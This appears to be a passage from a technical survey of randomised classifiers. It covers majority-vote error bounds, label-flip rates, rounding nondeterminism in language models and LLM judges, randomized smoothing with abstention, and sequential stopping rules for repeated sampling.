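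With several classes, the factor of two still applies to the overall error rate, but not to a particular mistake. Morvant, Koço and Ralaivola (2012), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification*, study how often a classifier mistakes one given class for another. They argue that this matters in automated diagnosis, for example, where a missed disease and a false alarm have different consequences. They prove that the vote makes a given mistake at most Q times as often as a single draw, where Q is the number of classes. The factor is Q because a class can win the vote with a share as low as 1/Q. Suppose that on every image of a cat, draws return "dog" 40 per cent of the time, "cat" 35 per cent and "fox" 25 per cent. The vote then mistakes every cat for a dog, which is 2.5 times as often as a single draw does.

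### The C-bound

The factor-two bound uses only the average of w, so it is the same whether errors are spread over many inputs or concentrated on a few. The C-bound also uses the disagreement d, the chance that two independent draws on the same input give different labels. With two classes, d is the average of 2w(1 − w) over the data.

Let M = 1 − 2w, which is the vote share of the correct class minus that of the wrong one. Its mean over the data is 1 − 2R. Its mean square is the average of 1 − 4w(1 − w), which is 1 − 2d. The vote is wrong only if M is zero or less. Cantelli's inequality limits the chance of this, provided that R is below one half. Earlier we applied it to the draws on one input, but here it applies to the inputs in a data set. It gives

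vote's error rate ≤ variance of M / mean square of M = 1 − (1 − 2R)²/(1 − 2d)

With R = 0.3 and d = 0.4, this is 1 − 0.16/0.2 = 0.2, whereas the factor-two bound gives 0.6.

A third bound uses the joint error e, the chance that two independent draws on the same input are both wrong. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, set out how it relates to the others. With two classes, two draws disagree exactly when one of them is wrong, so R = e + d/2. Since e is the average of w², Markov's inequality gives a vote error of at most 4e. For R = 0.3, the three bounds are:

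| Disagreement d | Factor-two bound | Joint-error bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0 |

The C-bound is the lowest of the three when d is greater than R, and the factor-two bound is the lowest when d is less than R. At a fixed Gibbs risk, more disagreement between draws helps the vote, because the errors are spread over many inputs, most of which still have a correct majority. Disagreement can't exceed 2R(1 − R), here 0.42. It reaches that limit only if exactly 30 per cent of draws are wrong on every input, and the vote is then always correct.

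Germain and colleagues show that whenever the C-bound is no greater than 2R, no better bound can follow from R and d alone. For R = 0.3 and d = 0.4, the worst case is a data set in which, on 80 per cent of inputs, a quarter of the draws are wrong, and on the other 20 per cent the draws are exactly tied, which counts as an error for the vote. But with the same R and d, the vote is always right if 20 per cent of draws are wrong on each of half the inputs and 40 per cent are wrong on each of the other half.

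The disagreement rate d is useful in practice because it can be estimated without true labels, by running a classifier twice on each input and counting how often the two predictions differ. If there are two classes and f is an input's flip probability, meaning the chance that a single draw differs from the majority vote, then two draws disagree with probability 2f(1 − f). This lies between f and 2f because f is at most one half, so the share of flips in the data set is between d/2 and d. For example, if two runs disagree on 4 per cent of inputs, between 2 and 4 per cent of single draws differ from the vote.

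The C-bound becomes unreliable when single draws are little better than chance. If 49 per cent of draws are wrong on every input, d is 0.4998 and the C-bound is zero. If d were estimated as 0.4990, the bound would be 0.8, and telling these two values apart would take more than a million pairs of runs. Viallard and colleagues describe a related problem with one standard way of allowing for sampling error. If the data set is small and the Gibbs risk is close to one half, the guarantee is close to 1 even when the C-bound measured on the data is low.

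Germain and colleagues tested how well the Gibbs risk, the disagreement and the C-bound track a vote's real error rate. They used AdaBoost, which builds a weighted vote of simple rules, so a single draw here picks one rule with probability proportional to its weight. They ran AdaBoost for 100 rounds on several two-class data sets and took measurements on test data every five rounds. The vote nearly always had a lower error rate than a single rule. The C-bound correlated almost linearly with the vote's error, while neither the Gibbs risk nor the disagreement correlated clearly with it.

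They also prove that for n equally weighted voters whose errors are independent across inputs, the C-bound is at most 1/(n(1 − 2R)²). With R = 0.3 and 100 voters, the bound is at most about 6 per cent. The result is a poor guide to repeated draws from one noisy network, because an image that is hard for one draw is usually hard for the others too.

### Guarantees for one fixed vote

So far R, d and e have been exact averages over all the inputs a classifier might meet. In practice they are estimated from a finite training sample, and PAC-Bayes theory adds a margin for the estimation error. Most PAC-Bayes guarantees for votes first bound R, d or e, then convert that into a bound on the vote's error. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) bounds the vote's error directly.

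In 2021, Zantedeschi and colleagues learned a probability distribution over the weights in a weighted vote. Their classifier samples new weights for each input, so it is still random, but each draw is already a complete vote. Their guarantee covers the average error over those draws. Bastian and colleagues build on this work, but they sample one set of weights, use it for every input, and prove a bound for that particular vote.

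Let r̂ be the vote's error rate on n training examples and r its true error rate. Let Q be the learned density at the sampled weights, and P the density there under a distribution fixed before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data and the sampling of the weights,

kl(r̂, r) ≤ (1/n) [ln(Q/P) + ln(2√n/δ)]

where kl(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)) measures how far apart two error rates are. The guarantee weakens if training has made the sampled weights much more likely than they were at the start. A second version replaces ln(Q/P) with a term that depends on the whole of both distributions. It is easier to optimise but gave looser bounds in every test.

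Their experiments covered 15 data sets, with ten runs on each and δ = 0.05. They set each method's weights by minimising that method's own bound. For four of the data sets, the table gives the guaranteed error rate followed by the test error rate, both in per cent.

| Data set | Factor-two | Joint-error | New weights each time | One fixed set of weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing images) | 53.2 / 25.3 | 58.7 / 21.1 | 22.6 / 21.4 | 22.6 / 21.4 |
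| Phishing (websites) | 25.7 / 11.3 | 35.6 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 8.2 | 15.3 / 7.9 |
| Haberman (survival after surgery) | 75.7 / 25.5 | 110.6 / 24.4 | 42.2 / 26.7 | 51.5 / 26.8 |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 46.9 / 22.1 | 53.3 / 17.0 | 24.8 / 22.3 | 26.8 / 24.1 |

On Fashion-MNIST, fixing the weights barely worsened the results, and the guarantee was about one percentage point above the measured error. Fixing them worsened the results more on Haberman, which has only 306 patients. Bastian and colleagues left the C-bound out of the comparison because existing methods for minimising it handle only two classes and are hard to scale to large data sets.

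They describe the test errors as comparable across methods, but on the Adult dataset the fixed vote misclassified 24.1 per cent of people, against 17.0 per cent for the joint-error method. Its error rate was identical in all ten runs, as it would be if the vote gave everyone the same label. A tighter guarantee can therefore come with a worse classifier. Leblanc and Germain report a similar trade-off for their own method, which improved on the bounds of popular alternatives by up to a factor of two but sometimes lost accuracy.

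For data sets with more than two classes, Bastian and colleagues split the training data in half and train two votes. The guarantee covers the average of their two error rates, so either vote alone could have up to twice the guaranteed error. The theory requires a finite set of voters, which were one-threshold rules or decision trees in all the experiments. A network with continuous Gaussian noise meets this requirement only if someone first fixes a finite set of noise samples.

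## How often labels flip in working systems

Däubener and Fischer measured the accuracy of six randomised networks on clean images, which no attacker had altered. They repeated each measurement ten times and reported the mean. The table shows results for four of the networks, in per cent. The last two columns give limits, calculated from the two accuracies, on the share of single draws that differ from the 100-draw average.

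| Network and data | One draw | 100 draws | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite mixture (random weights), FashionMNIST | 79.15 | 85.72 | 6.57 | 35.13 |
| Bayesian network, FashionMNIST | 83.03 | 85.21 | 2.18 | 31.76 |
| Noise added to the image, FashionMNIST | 85.76 | 88.27 | 2.51 | 25.97 |
| Dropout of 0.3, CIFAR10 | 92.08 | 92.74 | 0.66 | 15.18 |

The limits are far apart because flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), which tests language models on altered French text, calls a change from right to wrong a harmful flip and the reverse a helpful one. It also counts changes from one wrong answer to another. The accuracy difference is the share of harmful flips minus the share of helpful ones, while the flip rate is the sum of all three kinds. The flip rate is at its lower limit if every flip is harmful. The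 upper limit is the sum of the two error rates, because at least one of the two labels in any flip must be wrong.

*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports label flips whose effects on accuracy almost cancelled out. Language models labelled sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, and then labelled them again in a changed presentation. Of the 1,524 labels that changed, 701 went from right to wrong. The other 823 had been wrong, and about 699 of them (84.9 per cent) became right, so the number of correct labels fell by only about two. The changed presentation caused these flips, rather than random variation between runs, but flips between identical runs can cancel in the same way.

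### Estimating flips from the spread of accuracy

When a paper reports the standard deviation of accuracy across repeated runs, we can estimate how often two runs disagree. Let w again be the share of draws that mislabel a given input, and n the number of inputs. If the noise is independent from input to input, the variance of the accuracy is the average of w(1 − w) divided by n. Exactly one of two draws is right with probability 2w(1 − w), so

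share of inputs where exactly one of two draws is right = 2n × (standard deviation of accuracy)²

For the infinite mixture, the accuracy of a single draw had a standard deviation of 0.27 percentage points over 10,000 test images, which implies that 14.6 per cent of images change between right and wrong from one run to the next. For the dropout network, the standard deviation was 0.13 points, which implies 3.4 per cent. Accuracy can therefore vary by only a fraction of a point between runs even when one image in seven changes.

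These estimates are rough, because ten repeats determine a variance only to within about half its value. The formula also gives too high a figure if a network uses the same sampled weights for a whole batch of images, because the errors on those images are then correlated.

### Optical hardware

In optical hardware, the noise comes from the physics of the device and is independent from one image to the next. In *Quantum-limited stochastic optical neural networks operating at a few quanta per activation*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023) built a network that uses so little light that each hidden neuron may receive a single photon. Each neuron outputs 1 if its detector clicks and 0 otherwise. A detector clicks with probability 1 − exp(−λ), where λ is the average number of photons reaching it. On average, the detectors clicked about half the time.

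The network classified MNIST images of handwritten digits and averaged K readings of each hidden neuron before computing the logits. The output layer is linear, so this gives the same logits as averaging the logits of K separate draws. With unlimited readings, the result would be the mean-logit prediction.

Ma and colleagues simulated the network on all 10,000 test images and repeated the simulation 100 times. Accuracy was about 97 per cent with one reading and approached its limit with around five readings. The standard deviation of accuracy was around 0.1 percentage points. By the formula above, if each image is read twice, exactly one of the two readings is right on about 2 per cent of images. A single reading is wrong on about 3 per cent, so roughly two thirds of errors would recur on a second reading. This fraction is approximate because the reported standard deviation is rounded.

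They also ran the physical device on 100 images, 30 times each, with a computer calculating the output layer. The results agreed well with simulations that included the imperfections of the apparatus.

A further experiment computed both layers optically, with 400 hidden neurons and five readings. Accuracy was 92.0 per cent (standard deviation 2.3 points) at the lower of two light levels and 98.0 per cent (standard deviation 1.3 points) at the higher. If this experiment also used 100 images, exactly one of two runs was right on about 11 per cent of images at the lower level and 3 per cent at the higher. The hidden layer received the same amount of light at both levels. The extra light went to the output layer, where it reduced the noise in the logits, so accuracy improved as we would expect when s is smaller and m is unchanged.

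### Rounding in language models

At a temperature of zero, a language model always picks the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), so sampling adds no noise. Its output can still vary because computers round numbers, which makes the result of a long sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. On graphics processors (GPUs), that order depends on the hardware and the number of prompts processed together.

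In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. They compared the number formats BF16, FP16 and FP32, which store 7, 10 and 23 binary digits of precision respectively. With BF16, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek produced diverging text on over 90 per cent of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH500, compared with 2.2 per cent with FP32.

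The model can generate different text and still reach the same final answer. In BF16, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the 12 combinations was only 1.04 points on MATH500. It was 9.15 points on AIME'24, but that set has only 30 competition problems, so one changed answer moves the accuracy by 3.3 points.

Yuan and colleagues traced the divergence to near ties between the top two tokens. In their example, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while a second gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their softmax probabilities, so the logit gap was 0.125 in the first run and almost zero in the second. BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are spaced 0.125 apart, so if the logits were in that range, a single rounding step would account for the change.

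Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured rounding disturbances in six model families. They were 8 (2³) times as large in BF16 as in FP16, and 8,192 (2¹³) times as large in FP16 as in FP32, as expected from the difference in stored digits. Sindiramutty then trained a model to leave a wider gap between its top two tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this cut token flips by 35 per cent and the share of diverging outputs from 53.8 to 38.1 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. The remaining flips had a median logit gap of 0.125, the same as without the training. In terms of the law for a whole data set, the training lowered p(0), the density of near ties, but did not change s.

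A text classifier that computes its label in one pass generates no words, so a small error cannot grow from one word to the next. Kasa and colleagues analysed the 158 of their 180 classifiers that did clearly better than guessing. In full precision, changing the batch size flipped no labels in 226,104 comparisons. Switching to BF16 flipped no labels for a classifier built on the language model BERT, but it flipped about 1 per cent for classifiers built on GPT-2 that compare how probable the whole text is under each class. The GPT-2 classifiers add up a score for every token, so rounding errors can accumulate as the text gets longer.

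Kasa and colleagues also prove that if no logit moves by more than ε, a label can change only where the gap between the top two classes is at most 2ε, because the leading class can lose at most ε and its rival can gain at most ε. To test how well small margins identify flips, they recomputed only low-margin predictions, which made up 22 per cent of the total and included all 44 flips in the held-out test. Most low-margin predictions are still stable, because a label flips only if the rounding error also favours the rival class.

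*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities varied on several kinds of GPU and found less variation near 0 and 1. The softmax function would produce this pattern even if the logits varied equally everywhere. With two options, a small change δ in the gap between their logits moves a probability p by about p(1 − p)δ, which is largest when p is one half. A probability can therefore stay close to 0.99 even when the logits vary.

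Engineers can remove some of this variation by using calculation routines whose results do not depend on batch size. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), these routines make output repeatable on one type of GPU, but matrix multiplication is about 20 per cent slower and results can still differ between GPU types.

### Language models as judges

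Researchers often use one language model to judge the answers of others. A judge that picks the better of two answers is a classifier with the verdicts "first", "second" and "tie". In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four such judges on Google's cloud platform at temperature zero, ten times on each comparison with identical inputs. The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs on the same comparison that gave different verdicts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 4.9 per cent over 5,000 comparisons from the Arena-Hard benchmark and 5.3 per cent over 8,050 from AlpacaEval 2. On Arena-Hard, the rate was 0.13 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5.16 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

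Ayyagari's rate, like the disagreement rate d, compares one run with another. The earlier limits on the flip rate, d/2 and d, also hold with three verdicts, so between 2.5 and 4.9 per cent of Gemini's single verdicts on Arena-Hard differ from the majority.

On comparisons where Gemini ever changed its verdict, about 40 per cent of pairs of runs disagreed, so roughly 12 per cent of comparisons accounted for all the flips. Typically, two or three of the ten runs on an unstable comparison gave the minority verdict, since an 8–2 split makes 36 per cent of pairs disagree and a 7–3 split makes 47 per cent.

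Most of this variation averages out in a ranking. Gemini's top model, top three and top five were the same in all ten runs, although some adjacent models in the middle swapped places. The two Claude Sonnet judges were less consistent, and their top three or top five differed in about half of the pairs of runs.

Ayyagari did not isolate the cause of the flips but suggests that rounding and the way the platform distributes requests are likely sources. The platform may also have returned stored answers on some repeats, in which case the true flip rates are higher. Ayyagari describes the unstable comparisons as close calls but identifies them by their instability, so these results are not independent evidence that a small gap causes flips.

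Labels flip more often when judges sample their words. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges three times each on SummaC, a benchmark for testing whether a summary is consistent with its source. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. With two labels, chance disagreement is at most about one half, so two runs disagree on at most (1 − alpha)/2 of the summaries. The table adds this limit to their results. All columns except alpha are in per cent, and accuracy means balanced accuracy.

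| Judge | Alpha | Most disagreement between two runs | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy without sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 34 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 19 | 69.8 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 11 | 79.4 | 79.2 |

Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that turning off sampling makes the judges less accurate. The evidence for this is weak, because each drop is no larger than the standard deviation of accuracy between single runs. Turning off sampling is also not the same as taking the majority vote, because when a judge writes out its reasoning, choosing the most probable word at every step can lead to a verdict that most sampled runs would not reach.

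On MT-Bench, where the judge compares two conversations, Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 per cent of cases. When three runs are not unanimous, at least two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so two runs chosen at random would disagree in at least 25.8 per cent of cases.

Two further studies relate a judge's flips to the margin between its options, though both produced the flips by changing the input. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) added cues that might sway the judge. Each extra 0.1 of margin in the original verdict multiplied the odds of a flip by 0.47 (0.39 to 0.52 for individual models). At that rate, an extra 0.5 of margin divides the odds by about 44.

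*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) found a much weaker relation between the logit margin and flips when it swapped the order of the two answers. The swap changed between 19 and 47 verdicts out of 100, depending on which of four small judges gave them. Given one verdict that flipped and one that did not, using the margin to tell which flipped is right 58 per cent of the time for the smallest judge and 66 per cent for the next smallest, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This is probably because a preference for one position can shift the margin by a large amount, which varies between items, so even a wide margin does little to prevent a flip.

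Repeating the same 100 inputs in the same order changed no verdict for any of the four judges. A judge can therefore give repeatable verdicts and still depend heavily on an irrelevant detail. The sample is too small to show that flips never happen, since a true rate of up to about 3 per cent is consistent with seeing none in 100 trials.

### What a useful report contains

A useful report gives the accuracy of a single draw, the accuracy of the average, and the distribution of flip probability across inputs. It should also specify the type of average and the number of draws. The two accuracies show how much averaging improves accuracy, but not how many labels change or which inputs are affected.

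The distribution of flip rates across inputs matters because very different classifiers can have the same mean. Suppose one classifier flips on 5 per cent of draws for every input, and another flips on half of its draws for a tenth of inputs and never for the rest. Both have a mean flip rate of 5 per cent. A vote over three draws would remove most of the first classifier's flips. It would not help with the second classifier's unstable inputs, but a user could find those and send them to a person.

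Ayyagari recommends at least five runs per judge, with a confidence interval for the flip rate, and reports separately how many items ever change and how often they change. Five runs are enough to estimate a mean over thousands of items but too few to estimate the flip probability of a single input. If that probability is 0.3, the estimate from five runs has a standard error of 0.2. Even after ten runs, an input with a flip probability of 0.05 has a 60 per cent chance of never having flipped. The share of inputs that ever change grows with the number of runs, so it can be compared between studies only if they use the same number.

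Comparing each run with the majority of the same few runs underestimates the flip rate. If an input is exactly tied between two classes, half of all runs differ from either label. But with three runs, at most one can differ from the majority, and the measured rate averages only 25 per cent. Comparing pairs of runs avoids this bias, as does taking the majority from a separate, larger set of runs.

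Engineers who want to know how many labels a change to the system has altered also need the flip rate without the change. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which studies how far a small language classifier can shrink before its decisions change, describes earlier work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that accounts for this baseline when measuring the effect of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer digits. They report only the flips beyond those caused by restarting the model, changing the batch or switching the software that runs it. If quantizing a model changes 6 per cent of labels and restarting it changes 5 per cent, most of the 6 per cent may have nothing to do with quantization.

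## Averaging more draws, abstaining and reducing variance

The simplest way to get fewer wrong labels on a borderline input is to run the classifier several times and combine the results. Suppose we average the gap over S independent draws. The mean stays at m, but the standard deviation falls from s to s/√S because independent errors partly cancel. If the gap is Gaussian and m is positive, the single-draw formula Φ(−m/s) becomes

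probability of a wrong label from S draws = Φ(−√S · m/s)

| m/s | One draw | Average of ten draws | Draws needed for 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.0008 | 3 |
| 0.707 | 0.24 | 0.013 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 44 |
| 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.44 | about 1,080 |

The last column is (1.645 · s/m)², so halving m/s quadruples the number of draws needed. Averaging ten draws is plenty for the photograph with uncorrelated logits (m/s = 0.707) but barely helps for an input with m/s = 0.05.

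Even if the gap is not Gaussian, its average over many draws is usually close to Gaussian, by the central limit theorem. Cantelli's inequality bounds the error rate without that approximation, at 1/(1 + S·m²/s²), but when m/s = 0.05 it takes 7,600 draws to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent.

Over a whole data set, averaging S draws reduces the share of flips only in proportion to 1/√S. The share for single draws is about s · p(0)/√(2π), where p(0) is the density of inputs near a tie, and averaging replaces s with s/√S. In the earlier example, where 2 per cent of single draws flip, averages of 100 draws would disagree with the mean-logit prediction on 0.2 per cent of inputs, and averages of 10,000 draws on 0.02 per cent.

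### Counting votes

Many procedures count labels and ignore the logits. With two classes, let p be the vote share of the winning class. Hoeffding's inequality says that a vote over n draws picks the other class with probability at most exp(−2n(p − ½)²). To keep this below δ, it is enough to take

n = ln(1/δ) / (2(p − ½)²)

| Vote share p | Draws from Hoeffding's inequality, δ = 0.05 | Draws actually needed |
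|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 150 | about 67 |
| 0.51 | 15,000 | about 6,800 |

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of draws needed by more than a factor of two, but it captures the dependence on p correctly, in that an input ten times closer to a tie needs a hundred times as many draws.

Voting needs more draws than averaging logits when the gap is Gaussian, because a vote discards the size of each gap. At m/s = 0.05, the vote share is 0.52, and voting needs about 1,700 draws to reach a 5 per cent error, compared with 1,080 for averaging logits. Near a tie, the ratio is always π/2, or about 1.57. If the gap is symmetric but often takes extreme values, voting can need fewer draws than averaging.

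For more than two classes, *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of the bound that depends on Δ, the winner's vote share minus the runner-up's. After N draws from a classifier with K classes, the probability that the vote picks the wrong winner is at most (K − 1)·exp(−NΔ²/2). With Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives about 600 draws for two classes and 2,000 for a thousand, because the number of draws grows only logarithmically with the number of classes.

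Liu and colleagues prove that, even with two classes, any rule that picks the right winner with probability 1 − δ needs on average at least a constant times ln(1/δ)/Δ² draws, so no way of counting the draws avoids the factor 1/Δ².

### When the average is wrong

More draws bring the answer closer to what the classifier does on average, so when the average is wrong, enough draws make an error almost certain. If m/s is −0.707, a single draw is right 24 per cent of the time, but the average of ten draws is right only 1.3 per cent of the time. If the correct class has a vote share of 0.4 against one rival, a vote over 67 draws is right only about 5 per cent of the time. Liu and colleagues stress that their own method identifies a wrong majority answer with the same confidence as a right one, and that their analysis provides no way to distinguish the two.

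The choice of average also matters more as S grows. In the earlier case where the gap is +5 in 40 per cent of draws and −1 in the rest, averaging the logits over many draws almost always gives the correct label, while counting votes almost always gives the wrong one. With a few draws, either method can give either label.

### Answering or abstaining

Cohen and colleagues allow their smoothed classifier to withhold an answer. Their procedure, PREDICT, works as follows:

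1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to n copies of the input and record the base classifier's label for each.
2. Find the two classes with the most votes, with counts n_A and n_B.
3. Test whether a fair coin could plausibly have split n_A + n_B votes this unevenly.
4. If the probability of so uneven a split is at most α, return the leading class. Otherwise abstain.

Suppose that 100 votes fall on only two classes and α = 0.001. A fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 67 to 33, in either direction, with probability 0.0009, so PREDICT returns the leading class. For 66 to 34 the probability is 0.0018, so it abstains. The leading class does not need a majority of all votes. If it gets 40 votes, the next class gets 10 and the other 50 are scattered over many classes, PREDICT still returns the leading class, because a fair coin would very rarely give a split as uneven as 40 to 10.

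PREDICT abstains more often when the vote is closer. With two classes and 100 draws, it hardly ever abstains when the true vote share is 0.8, but it abstains 22 per cent of the time at 0.7 and 91 per cent of the time at 0.6. Even at 0.6, the class with the most votes out of 100 would nearly always be the right one, so a strict α makes PREDICT withhold many answers that would have been right.

Cohen and colleagues prove that PREDICT returns a class other than the true majority vote with probability at most α. This bound counts all runs, including those where PREDICT abstains, so the error rate among the runs that give an answer can be much higher. If the true vote share is 0.501, PREDICT answers in about 1 run in 1,100, and almost half of those answers name the wrong class. Liu and colleagues make the same distinction for their method, where the error rate among answered questions can be as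 high as the overall bound divided by the probability of answering.

Cohen and colleagues ran PREDICT on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, with noise of standard deviation 0.25 and α = 0.001. It abstained on 12 per cent of images with 100 draws, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. With 100 draws, each prediction took 0.15 seconds and accuracy was 65 per cent.

These abstention rates are what we would expect if images were spread evenly over small leads between the top two classes. The lead that PREDICT requires, as a share of the votes for those two classes, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, from 34 percentage points at 100 votes to about 10 at 1,000 and 3 at 10,000. Each tenfold increase in draws should therefore cut abstentions by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. Starting from 12 per cent, that gives 3.8 and then 1.2 per cent, which match the reported figures after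 rounding. If the pattern continued, an abstention rate of 0.1 per cent would take about 1.4 million draws per image. Ordinary images seldom fall in the range where PREDICT abstains, but an attacker can push an image into it.

### Spending more draws on harder inputs

Any fixed number of draws is too many or too few for almost every input. Voráček (2024) notes in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that ten draws may be enough, in which case the other 99,990 of a standard 100,000 are wasted. For other inputs even 100,000 may be too few, and the user cannot simply take more and test again, because the first test has already used up the allowed error probability α.

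The obvious remedy is to stop when one class is far enough ahead. Suppose that a two-class vote stops as soon as one class leads by eight votes:

| Vote share of the winning class | Average number of draws | Chance of naming the wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | almost zero |
| 0.6 | 37 | 3.8 per cent |
| 0.51 | 63 | 42 per cent |

At a vote share of 0.6, the rule is more accurate than a fixed vote of 67 draws and uses just over half as many. At 0.51, it stops long before there are enough draws to identify the majority class reliably. Stopping at a fixed lead is safe only if the user knows in advance how close the input can be to a tie.

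Repeating an ordinary statistical test after every draw has a similar flaw. Each test has a small chance of a false result, and these chances accumulate. On an exact tie, a test with a fixed threshold will produce a false winner if someone keeps drawing for long enough.

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, handle the problem by drawing in stages and giving each stage an equal part of α. They test whether an image can be certified at a chosen radius, which requires its vote share to exceed a threshold. The threshold is 0.84 when the radius equals the standard deviation of the noise. Each stage takes fresh draws. If the share is clearly above or below the threshold, testing stops; otherwise, the next and much larger stage begins.

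They used stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 draws on CIFAR-10, with both the radius and the noise level at 0.25. The first stage settled 75.4 per cent of images, the second 16.0 per cent and the third 5.6 per cent, which left 3.0 per cent for the last. On average, an image needed about a twentieth of the standard 100,000 draws. These shares imply that the last 3 per cent of images used about four fifths of all the draws. At a radius of 0.75, the number of draws fell only sixfold, because the required vote share is much higher and establishing it takes many draws even if they all agree.

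*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses a small initial sample to roughly estimate the vote share for an image. It then sets the number of draws for that image so that stopping early reduces the certified radius by only a limited amount.

Voráček replaces the stages with a confidence sequence. An ordinary confidence interval contains the true vote share with probability 1 − α at one sample size fixed in advance. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every draw, and with probability 1 − α all the intervals contain the true share. The user can therefore check the interval after every draw and stop at any time. Near a tie, the intervals need to be only slightly wider, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of draws.

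One of Voráček's constructions uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each vote at odds that would be fair if the vote share were q. If q is the true share, the gambler cannot expect to make money, and the probability that the stake ever grows by a factor of 1/α is at most α. When the stake grows that much, we can rule out q. Running the game for every q at once leaves an interval of values not yet ruled out. With α = 0.001, thirteen unanimous votes are enough to rule out a vote share of one half. A test with the number of draws fixed in advance would need eleven, so being able to stop at any time requires two extra draws here.

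The table shows the average number of draws each method needed to decide whether a CIFAR-10 image had a certificate of a given radius.

| Radius | Horváth's stages | Voráček's betting method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,976 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 3,593 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 4,623 | 2,130 |

Voráček attributes part of the difference to the equal division of α, which makes the small early stages too strict. The staged method also stops after its last stage, even without a decision, whereas a confidence sequence can continue for as long as the user's computing budget allows.

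Two further works make it safe to stop an existing fixed-sample test early. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) tracks the probability, given the data so far and assuming the null hypothesis is true, that the full test would reject it. It proves that the resulting sequential test agrees with the original at the final sample size. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, stop the test when this predicted probability crosses a threshold.

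We can apply the idea to PREDICT with 100 votes and two classes. After each vote, we calculate the chance that the final split would be at least 67 to 33 if a fair coin decided the remaining votes, and we answer once this chance reaches 0.9. If the two classes are equally likely, the probability of ever answering stays below 0.001. But the rule needs 43 unanimous votes to stop, while the betting method needs 13, because the rule is meant to reproduce a decision designed for 100 votes.

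All of these methods still run the network on noisy copies of every new input, as *RRISE* (2026) points out in its review of early stopping. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on class probabilities and report that this cuts the computation needed to certify an image nearly tenfold. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a proxy for the certificate that takes little computation and samples only when necessary, so early stopping would reduce its computation too.

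### Repeated answers from language models

The same problem arises with language models when users sample several answers to a question and keep the most common one, a technique known as self-consistency. Each answer can take seconds to generate, so users often draw between 8 and 64. The possible answers may also be unknown in advance, so the most likely one might not have appeared yet.

A popular stopping rule, Adaptive-Consistency, uses only the two highest vote counts, v₁ and v₂. As *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) describes it, the rule starts by assuming that every value of the leader's true share, θ, is equally likely. After the votes, θ follows a Beta(v₁ + 1, v₂ + 1) distribution, and sampling stops once the probability that θ exceeds one half passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.95, sampling stops after four unanimous answers, when the probability is 0.97. But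 if two answers are equally likely, the first four draws agree one time in eight, so the threshold does not limit the rate of false leaders to 5 per cent.

Such rules may rarely do harm in practice, because few questions are that close. *From Discovery to Decision* (2026) replayed 2,000 multiple-choice questions with 16 votes each and checked whether stopping early changed the 16-vote result. Stopping only when the remaining votes could not change the winner saved 28.4 per cent of the calls to the model. Adaptive-Consistency at 0.95 saved 40.8 per cent and changed 0.30 per cent of the results. On a close question, however, the 16-vote winner may itself differ from the model's true majority.

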